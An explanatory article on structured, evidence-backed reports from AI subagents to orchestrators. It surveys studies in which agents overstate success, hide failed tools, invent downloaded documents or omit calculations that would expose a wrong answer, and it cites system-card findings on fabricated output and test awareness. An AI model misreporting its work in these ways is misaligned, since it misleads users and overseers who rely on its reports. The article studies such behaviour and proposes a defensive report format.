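# Evidence-carrying reports from subagents to orchestrators

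## What is an evidence-carrying report?

An evidence-carrying report is a message in which one AI agent tells another what it did and found, and supports each statement with evidence the receiver can check. This evidence may be a quotation with its source, a list of the lines changed in a file, the log of a test run or the output of a command. If the agent has no such evidence for a statement, it marks the statement as its own inference. These reports are useful when one agent divides a job among several others and has to combine their results without having watched them work.

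### Agents, context and delegation

An agent here is a large language model (a program that produces text, such as Claude or GPT) running in a loop with tools. The model cannot open a file or a web page by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request to run a command or fetch a page. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes another call or an answer. The harness also keeps a transcript of every message, tool call and tool result in the run.

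Everything the model takes into account has to fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. A long job fills the window with file contents, search results and abandoned attempts, and the model's answers can get worse as this material piles up, even before the window is full.

The usual remedy is to split the job among agents. An orchestrator divides the task and combines the results. Each part goes to a subagent, or worker, which does it in its own context window and returns a report. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, compares subagents to browser tabs opened for a side question.

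The report is deliberately short. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent trying to diagnose a technical fault. Looking up an order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to the agent's context, and it needs almost none of them. If a subagent does the lookup, 50 to 100 tokens reach the main agent. The developer Simon Willison suggests the same arrangement for large test suites with verbose output, where a subagent reads the full output and passes on only the failures.

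The transcript stays with the harness instead of entering the orchestrator's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Thoughtworks engineer Rahul Garg (2026) describes a coding session in which transcripts did enter it. The orchestrator had four subagents and suggested checking on the ones still running. The tool it used returned a subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, and a second status check did the same. All of this stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. When Garg asked, the orchestrator responded that this had used more tokens than the four agents' duplicated effort. Garg had no token counts to test that against and treats it as a hypothesis.

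### A research system from question to answer

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how Claude's Research feature answers a question by searching the web and the user's connected documents.

A lead agent receives the question, plans an approach, and saves the plan to memory outside the context window so that it isn't lost when the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Anthropic adopted detailed briefs after short ones failed. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

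The subagents search in parallel. After each batch of results, a subagent evaluates their quality, identifies what is still missing and adjusts its next query. When done, it returns its findings, which in the post's example are a list of companies that make AI agents. In 2025, the lead agent had to wait for all the subagents to finish and could not steer one midway. Once it has all the findings, it combines them and decides whether to send out more subagents.

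Once the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the research report to look for the places in the sources that the citations should point to. The user then receives the report with its citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, though multi-agent systems use many times the tokens of an ordinary chat.

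The citation step, which systematically searches for support, starts after the lead agent has decided which findings to believe, though subagents may have named some sources earlier. The citations therefore help the user more than they help the lead agent. An evidence-carrying report moves this step earlier, to when a subagent hands over its findings.

Anthropic recommends part of this in the post's appendix, as general advice to developers rather than as a description of the Research feature. It suggests that subagents save certain outputs, such as code, reports and charts, in a file system and pass only "lightweight references" back to the coordinator. The aim is to avoid a game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it. A file stays the same however many agents pass on its address, and no agent uses tokens to copy it from one conversation into the next.

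### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic has since built more ways to run agents together, and now recommends them more sparingly. Claude Code gained agent teams in February 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a lead agent delegates to teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with one another. That April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compared five designs and recommended that most developers start with an orchestrator and subagents. It also warned that, in this design, information one subagent needs from another has to pass through the orchestrator, and that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

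By October, Anthropic was advising the use of fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several corporate deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools only when needed frequently beat a team of subagents on quality, and often on cost and speed too. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language summary, gives as one reason that every handover between agents is a summary that loses some information. Anthropic still recommends subagents for verification, parallel work and jobs that overload a single context, and still names its research system as an example.

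The basic exchange has hardly changed since the research system of 2025. In the late-2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes a subagent as working in its own context and returning only the summary. However, subagents now run in the background by default and can start subagents of their own. This nesting makes reports harder to judge, since a summary may now rest on other summaries.

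Stored outputs, previously described in the appendix, are now built into products. According to the newsletter writer Hightower, a coordinator and its workers in Anthropic's Managed Agents service exchange outputs through a shared file system, while each keeps its own history.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger system that did the same with mathematics. A lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The helpers claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, and submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so no one had to trust a helper's claim that a statement was proved. Most jobs don't have such a complete checker. The orchestrator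 has to rely on the worker's report, and what it can check depends on what the worker included.

### Claims, evidence and artifacts

A claim is one checkable statement within a report. "I updated the billing module and it works" contains two claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

An evidence item is a quotation, link, diff, log or output that the report attaches to a claim so that the receiver can check it. A diff lists the differences between two versions of a file line by line. In sample instructions from UT Austin lecture slides, a subagent must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and return the cause, one minimal fix and "file:line evidence", meaning the file name and line number that show the cause. The orchestrator can then open the file at that line to check the stated cause.

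An artifact is a stored product of the work, such as a file, a patch, a log or a saved web page. A test log that the harness saves to disk is an artifact, and it is also an evidence item if a worker cites it for the claim that the tests pass. Instead of pasting the log into its report, the worker can send a pointer, which is a short reference such as a file path and line number. The orchestrator can then open the log if needed.

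These definitions leave an orchestrator with three things it might receive: a bare conclusion, a conclusion with evidence, or the whole transcript.

An orchestrator that receives only a conclusion can either believe the worker or redo some of the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well models choose whom to believe. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it knew only through the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the unreliable scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the smaller Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

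Subagents don't normally lie on a schedule, so we can't infer much about everyday delegation from those percentages. Unlike the listener, though, an orchestrator that has divided the job well has no second report to compare with the first, because no two subagents do the same work.

The whole transcript, by contrast, contains nearly everything a checker could want, including the failed commands that the worker did not think worth mentioning. But reading it fills the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was meant to keep out, as Garg discovered by accident.

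A conclusion with evidence is a few lines longer than a bare conclusion. The orchestrator can open the evidence for the claims its next step depends on and skip the rest, and the transcript is still in storage if a dispute arises. Such reports also suit the way agents currently cooperate best. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined prompt as input and defined responses and artifacts as output, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers.

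### An example: three jobs and one sentence

Take a constructed case. A company's code repository uses a function called `send_batch()` from a vendor's library. The vendor has deprecated it, which means that the function still works but will disappear from a later release, and that programmers should switch to its replacement, `submit_batch()`. The orchestrator asks a worker to replace the old function throughout the repository, run the tests, and find the date on which the vendor will remove it. Some time later the worker sends back its report:

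> All uses replaced, tests pass, removal is in March.

Every word of this may be true. But a worker that had searched one folder, run one test file and half-remembered a date from its training could have sent the identical sentence, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have measured how often agents' reports outrun their work in this way. From the report alone, the orchestrator cannot tell:

- which folders and file types the worker searched, and whether it looked for code that reaches the function under another name
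- which files it changed, and whether it edited anything outside the task, such as the tests themselves
- which test command it ran, and whether that covered the whole suite or a part of it
- how many tests the test runner skipped
- whether the tests ran after the last edit or before it
- which year the March belongs to, and which version of the library
- whether the date comes from the vendor, from somebody else's web page, or from the worker's own guess based on past releases
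- what the worker tried without success and left out.

The orchestrator could check some of this itself. If it has access to the same repository, it can search for `send_batch` and rerun the tests, though this repeats part of the work it delegated. The date is harder to check because nothing in the repository would reveal a mistake, so the orchestrator would have to search for the vendor's announcement from scratch. The worker was also asked for a date but reported only a month, "March". The vendor may not have announced anything more exact, or the worker may have dropped the day when it shortened its findings.

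The sentence also states all three claims with the same certainty, although they need different kinds of evidence. A log can record that the tests passed. The removal date can be checked against what the vendor has published. "All uses replaced" is harder to support because it claims that no uses remain, and a diff of the lines the worker changed cannot show the ones it missed.

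## How often do agents' reports say more than their work supports?

Reports as thin as the one about `send_batch()` are common in real software projects, and many of them overstate what the agent did or established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the most direct count so far in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work behind them and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or if the agent's own records did not support it.

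The agents wrote these reports for human developers rather than orchestrators, as did the agents in nearly all the research on this question. But these results are still the best available guide to what an orchestrator receives, because a subagent is usually the same sort of model writing from the same sort of transcript.

### Checking 435 reports against the record

The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to log and publish. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 whose scope they could not determine. One author labeled the claims in each remaining report by comparing them with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels.

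The annotators marked a claim faithful only if the records supported its full scope, the conditions it mentioned and the version of the software it described. They marked a claim unfaithful only if they found contrary evidence or a specific assertion that went beyond the records. A missing test was not enough by itself, since an agent can truthfully report an edit that it never tested.

Of the 162 affected reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The annotators could settle nearly six claims per report on average, and Yang and colleagues' scores for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of those were unfaithful. An orchestrator that discarded every report containing an unfaithful claim would therefore lose many sound claims too.

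The 37% could be too low, because a report counts as clean if the records had too little detail to settle its doubtful claims. The figure also may not apply to other settings, because developers who publish their sessions are probably early adopters and the collection contains no proprietary company code. Sessions that developers abandoned may have left no logs. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, and a company would have to measure its own rate.

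### What the false claims are about

In one session, a developer told the agent that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The agent examined the routine only after the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine split its database commands into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, which every chunk did. The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit created no tables.

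Yang and colleagues use this case to introduce a second part of their study, which sorts false claims by type. For this they needed claims that were clearly wrong, so they looked for cases in which a developer challenged a report and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. They found 395 such claims. The records were good enough to classify 339 of them, which fell into eleven subtypes:

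| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong number or measurement | 11 |
| | Wrong account of what the agent did, or when | 13 |
| | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source of information | 3 |
| | Work or result credited to the wrong object | 13 |
| | Work or result credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Completeness claimed while a required part is missing | 110 |
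| | Behavior promised under a condition the code does not handle | 71 |
| | Intermediate result taken as proof that something works | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Cause asserted without enough evidence | 25 |
| | Incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |

A few claims carry more than one label, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

Agents' unsupported claims are mostly overstatements of success, often based on real achievements. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the developer wanted updated) was unchanged. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it was run on the previous version, and the new one had not yet started. In both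 cases, an orchestrator could read the logs and find no errors in them. To catch the mistake, it would have to notice that the logs were for the wrong repository or the old version.

Delegation played a part in one of the faulty explanations. An agent investigating why an audio program was silent had delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio data and that this caused the silence, although no test had isolated the component.

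These proportions describe errors that a developer noticed and the agent conceded. Subtle errors are harder to notice, so they are probably more common than the table shows.

### What it costs to clear up a false claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of these cases from the first report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. On average, dealing with the problem took 4.3 further messages from the user, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes. The medians are lower, at three messages, 19 tool calls and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

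The minutes cover only the time that the agent and its tools were running, not the time the developer spent reading, testing and typing. But they include finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even if the agent had reported that the job was incomplete. The figures are therefore a rough measure of the whole incident rather than of the effect of the false statement alone.

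Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The rate was still 31% without the message in which they first complained. Broken software also annoys people, so the false report doesn't explain all of the dissatisfaction.

### What developers notice

The disputed claims came from a larger collection of complaints that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The sessions dated from September 2024 to April 2026 and came from SWE-chat and a second source of public logs. A language model extracted possible episodes, and a second pass removed almost half of them because the conversation did not support them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118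 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent said that an upload, a test or a feature had succeeded, and the developer replied in the next message that it had not. The share was higher in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code-editor sessions (20.36%). Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to delegate broader tasks on the command line, though the two groups also used different agents for different work.

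Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment of all kinds became less frequent per message over time, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of what remained. This growing share is weak evidence for the interpretation that agents' coding is improving faster than their reporting. The rise was not statistically significant within editor sessions alone or within command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions, which have more of these episodes, became more common in the later months, and this could account for much of the overall rise.

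The method misses a false claim if the developer believed it or fixed the problem without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues built their classification from these annotations, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Reports on work that has failed

An honest report is easy to write when everything has gone well. Two studies concentrate on the harder case.

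*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Software checks the final state of the database, so it can tell whether an agent that promised a refund issued it. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message claimed success, which Advani calls false success. Pattern-matching software sorted the messages by phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot", and agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

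Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but in its reasoning it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The type of task mattered even more. False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, it made up 3%. Advani does not conclude that agents report more honestly when somebody else can check, because only the telecom tasks allowed this, and they differed from the others in other ways too.

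Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps such as email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so there is no wording to interpret. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure, and the models were from the GPT-4 generation.

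The study also suggests that an orchestrator will struggle to judge a report by reading it. Advani asked five language models to read the runs and decide whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64 on tau2-bench. Giving the models the exact requirements of the task did not help. They took confident closing language as evidence of success, but false successes contain that language too. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, though when it flagged a tenth of the runs, half of those flags were wrong. The judges were older models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra did much better by comparing each claim with the records.

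In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks each, such as answering a medical question from an attached file, and sabotaged the environment to make the tasks impossible. Another model then judged whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

When the file-reading tool was broken, agents failed to mention it in 62.5% of tasks on average. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%, and Kimi K2 the highest, at 97.5%. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average rose to 76%. In another set of tasks, where the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was next to it, agents answered from the wrong file without saying so 54% of the time.

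In the last two sets, the agent had to download a document and often then use it. When agents had no download tool, they concealed the failure in 72% of tasks on average. When the document did not exist, they concealed this in 61% of tasks, and in 45% they wrote a fake document and saved it as if they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues graded this leniently, counting any hint that the contents were synthetic as honest. GPT-5 was honest in every task where the document did not exist, but it hid the missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks.

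The wording of the request made a large difference. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models with the highest rates of undisclosed failure, the rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one, from 87.5% to 52.5% for another, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. An orchestrator that requires a worker to fill in a field, without allowing "could not determine", may be prompting it to guess. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still failed to disclose the problem in 25% to 50% of tasks.

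### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | What it counts | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled reports from real sessions | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports that drew an objection | All episodes in which a developer objected | 23% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing messages that claim success | Failed runs | 36% |
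| Advani, AppWorld | Recorded statuses of "success" | Failed runs with a status, two agent designs | 76% |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers that hide the obstacle | Impossible tasks, by type of sabotage | 54–76% |

The first and third rates are almost identical only by coincidence. The 616 false successes that Advani found are 36% of the failed runs but only about 6% of all runs. If the agents had failed half as many of their customer service tasks, the 36% might have stayed the same while the 6% halved.

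The studies also use different definitions of a false report. One agent in the SWE-chat sessions correctly created four to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. Yang and colleagues count this report as unfaithful, but Advani would not, because the task succeeded. Tang and colleagues would count it only because the developer objected.

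The studies also differ in the models they tested, which range from GPT-4-Turbo to agents of 2026, and in the people or programs that decided what was false. Averaging their rates would therefore not be meaningful. Across the studies, though, false reports are common enough to plan for, and the same model can be far more or less reliable depending on the task.

### What developers report about their own models

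Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model, states that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

The context makes the sentence weaker than it sounds. Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents, and mentioned the relayed claims as something that "internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested." Anthropic printed the review, called it broadly reasonable and promised to study settings with subagents, but gave no rate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often agents claim to have read files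 they never opened, quotes the sentence as something Anthropic acknowledges, but omits the part about preliminary measurements.

Still, if the pattern is real, a subagent's false claim can reach the user with the orchestrator's authority behind it.

Anthropic also reports that people who tried Opus 5 before release complained of overconfident claims, sometimes based on made-up data, which the model later dramatically retracted. An automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes found some in which the model fabricated command output, file contents or citations for work it had not done. Yet monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic found that less than 0.01% of responses seriously misrepresented the computation behind them. This is compatible with the 37% from real coding sessions, because the monitoring covered much more serious cases and counted them as a share of all responses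 rather than of final reports.

Newer models may overstate their work less often. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described them as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that they had completed a task. But it also described them as less honest under pressure, and more willing to assert something they knew to be false if a system prompt (the standing instructions for a session) asked them to and the harm seemed low.

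The finding about completed tasks comes from simulated scenarios, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites a figure for the next model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behavior, so nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount the scores.

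Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI has seen the same problem and lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work by GPT-5.6.

### Error, carelessness and deception

An agent can write a false report by mistake, for example by miscounting files. It can also be careless and report that a fix works without having tried it. Or it can deceive by writing the report to hide a failure it knows about.

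Most of the studies cannot distinguish between these. Comparing a report with the final state of a database shows only that the report was false. Comparing it with the transcript is more informative because it shows whether the agent had any basis for the claim. The agent that "fixed" the missing tables never checked that they existed, so it was at least careless, but the transcript doesn't show whether it had any doubts. Tang and colleagues tried to assign a cause to each episode, but 48% of their cause labels for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine".

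Guo and colleagues do use the word "deception", but they define it without reference to intent. Let Φ be a function that returns 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it does not. It can judge the task's goal *g* against either the agent's final report *R* or its full record of actions *τ*. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

that is, when the report looks like success and the record is one of failure. An honest mistake could satisfy this formula. Some of their transcripts do suggest more than a mistake. In one, the agent searched for the dose of a drug, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The evidence of failure was right there in its context. Even so, Guo and colleagues think that such behavior can arise without any aim to deceive, from a habit of always producing an answer.

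The best evidence of intent comes from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic describes a multiple-choice accounting question on which Opus 5 calculated 3,300, which was not among the options, and decided to answer 3,600 instead. In its reasoning, it noticed that a detailed breakdown would expose the inconsistency and decided to leave the breakdown out. The answer then presented 3,600 as the result of the calculation. An orchestrator with only the report could not have known that the calculation had produced a different figure.

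The distinction matters to an orchestrator mainly because it affects how far evidence can be trusted. If the worker attaches a directory listing or a test log, the orchestrator can use it to catch a miscount or an untested fix. But an agent that hides a failure may also produce false evidence. In the experiments with nonexistent documents, a user who checked for the downloaded file would often have found a correctly named file whose contents the agent had invented.

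### Is training to blame?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that a grader scores highly. Tang and colleagues suggest that the rewards favor working code and a finished appearance because these are easier to measure than honest reporting. Guo and colleagues add that a tool failure often appears to the agent as another line of text, with no penalty for continuing as if the tool had worked.

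The judges in Advani's study rated runs with confident closing language as more complete whether or not the agent had succeeded. If such a judge awarded the rewards in training, it would reinforce confident language. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict what an agent's tools will return, began adding assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from the judge went up without any gain in accuracy. However, that model was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work.

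Training can presumably also reduce overclaiming. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's perfect record on the nonexistent documents to OpenAI's measures against deception, but its poor record with the missing download tool suggests that the effect of those measures did not generalize very far.

None of these studies trained the same agent under different rewards and compared the reports, so the evidence that training is to blame remains circumstantial. Yang and colleagues propose a version of this experiment that gives the agent feedback on each claim in its report as well as on the task. They warn that an agent might learn to evade an imperfect checker. It might also learn to claim less, so they would score an overly hedged report lower than an accurate one.

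## What should a subagent's report contain?

Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified were based on real evidence, such as an edit or a passing test, that established less than the agent said. They therefore recommend that a report of success contain six fields: the claim, its status, the artifact or revision it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and whatever remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports change what a recipient decides, so the case for the format rests on their examples.

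### The six fields

| Field | Contents | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that could turn out to be false | "Done" covers several claims, and some of them are true |
| Status | Observed, inferred or not checked | A guess reads like a measurement |
| Evidence | A quotation or log line, or a pointer to a stored file | The orchestrator has to repeat the work to check it |
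| Version or date | The revision of the code, or the date of the source | A result from the old version vouches for the new one |
| Conditions | The command, inputs and surroundings of the check | A test with a stand-in passes for a test of the real thing |
| Unverified | What the worker did not check | The orchestrator takes silence for success |

The status field needs a strict rule for what counts as a check, and the one used in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) would work here. Under that rule, an agent has verified its work only if, after producing a result, it obtains outside evidence about whether the result meets a requirement. Running the tests or opening the finished file to look for an expected property counts, but writing "looks correct" or calling the tool that ends the task does not. A narrow check counts only for the property it covers.

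The version field catches a mistake that a reader would otherwise have no reason to suspect. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. If the agent had reported which version it ran, comparing that version with the delivered file would have revealed the mismatch.

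Open questions get their own field because they are easily lost. According to *Sequential subagents* (the UT Austin lecture slides with the PDF example), source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things to disappear when one agent summarizes another's summary. The slides offer no measurements, but an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

### The example as a complete report

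The worker that replaced `send_batch()` reported, "All uses replaced, tests pass, removal is in March." With the six fields, its report might look like this, where a "commit" is a saved version of the code, identified by a string of letters and digits.

```
1. CLAIM       I replaced 14 calls to send_batch() in 6 files.
   STATUS      Observed
   EVIDENCE    reports/change.diff
   VERSION     Commit 9fa03d1
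   CONDITIONS  Compared with commit 4e1b7c2, where I started
   UNVERIFIED  Nothing known

2. CLAIM       The name send_batch no longer appears in the repository.
   STATUS      Observed
   EVIDENCE    reports/search.txt
   VERSION     Commit 9fa03d1
   CONDITIONS  Text search of every tracked file
   UNVERIFIED  Code that assembles the name while running

3. CLAIM       No code in the repository still uses the old function.
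   STATUS      Inferred from claim 2
   EVIDENCE    reports/search.txt; src/dispatch.py, line 88
   VERSION     Commit 9fa03d1
   CONDITIONS  Assumes the live settings do not name the old function
   UNVERIFIED  Line 88 calls whichever function the live settings
               name. I have no access to those settings.

4. CLAIM       412 tests passed, 0 failed, 9 skipped.
   STATUS      Observed
   EVIDENCE    reports/test.log, last line
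   VERSION     Commit 9fa03d1, after my last edit
   CONDITIONS  Full suite, with a mock of the vendor's server
   UNVERIFIED  The 9 skipped tests, which need the real server

5. CLAIM       The vendor plans to remove send_batch() in March 2027.
   STATUS      Observed
   EVIDENCE    "Version 5.0, planned for March 2027, removes
               send_batch()." Saved page: reports/notice.html
   VERSION     Notice of September 14, 2026, read December 4, 2026
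   CONDITIONS  Read on the vendor's own website
   UNVERIFIED  The exact day. The notice gives only the month.

6. CLAIM       submit_batch() retries failed batches as the old
               function did.
   STATUS      Not checked
   EVIDENCE    None
   VERSION     Library version 4.2
   CONDITIONS  None
   UNVERIFIED  The whole claim
```

"All uses replaced" is now three claims of different strength. The third is probably the most important to the orchestrator. It is also the weakest, but the report now makes clear that someone with access to the live settings could resolve it. "March" now includes a year and is identified as a planned date.

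The worker includes the sixth claim, which nobody asked about, because the orchestrator might otherwise assume it and tests with a mock server (a simple stand-in for the real one) would not reveal a difference. A worker can't list everything it hasn't checked, so it should list what the recipient is likely to take for granted.

### A precedent from intelligence analysis

Claims 2 and 3 differ in what the worker saw and what it concluded. US intelligence agencies have a written standard for separating observations from conclusions. Congress demanded better analytic standards in 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

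The third of its nine "tradecraft" standards requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments are conclusions that rest on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. They should explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment.

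In the example, the search result is the underlying information. The claim that no code still uses the old function is a judgment, and it depends on the assumption that the live settings don't name that function. If the assumption is wrong, part of the program will stop working after an upgrade to version 5.0. A deprecation warning for `send_batch()` in the live logs would be an indicator that the assumption is wrong. A worker that followed ICD 203 strictly would add both the consequence and the indicator to claim 3.

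ICD 203 also assigns numerical ranges to probability words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. A worker could use the same scale for its inferences, but each probability would be another claim that the orchestrator hasn't checked.

The standard is hard to apply consistently. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience of marking essays scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly adapted version of the official rubric. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. The study measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether high-scoring reports reach more accurate conclusions.

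One rater complained that the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the report did this badly. Similarly, a subagent can fill in every status field and still put half of its guesses under "observed".

### Three claims rewritten

Three of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe show where the line falls in practice.

In one, an agent ran Biome, a linter, which is a program that looks for errors and untidy formatting in code without running it. The agent filtered the output so that only lines containing "Checked" remained. What it saw was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside a list of problems. The agent had observed that the linter ran, and inferred that it found nothing. It could have written:

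> Biome checked 236 files and applied no fixes. I kept only the summary line of its output, so I don't know whether it listed any errors.

An agent that writes the second sentence will probably realize that it can run the command again without the filter.

Another agent had rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent, because OpenCode hung on startup. The plugin passed a test on its own in 19 milliseconds, with a mock client in place of OpenCode. The agent reported that it "should start normally". The user tried immediately, and it hung again. "Should" does express some doubt, but the user could not tell from it that the test had never touched OpenCode's real services. A better version, close to one that Yang and colleagues propose, is:

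> The plugin initialized in 19 ms in a standalone test with a mock client. I have not yet started it in OpenCode.

The third case is the silent audio program, where an agent turned a delegated suggestion into a statement of fact. The suspect was a media-stream destination, the component that passes processed sound on to the player. The agent then wrote a replacement, which built successfully, but a successful build shows nothing about why the old version was silent. Bypassing the wider chain of audio processing later succeeded too. This still did not identify the cause, because it removed several components at once. The claim should have been marked as inferred:

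> Playback is silent. A subagent suggested that the media-stream destination may receive no sound from the components before it, but no test has isolated the destination.

### Inferences that arrive as tool results

An orchestrator can easily repeat the audio agent's mistake, because a subagent's report often arrives in the same form as the contents of a file. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call this "semantic laundering" in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. Their example is a tool named "risk_assessor" that asks a second language model about a task and returns "High risk". The software records the answer as an observation because a tool returned it, although it is only another model's opinion.

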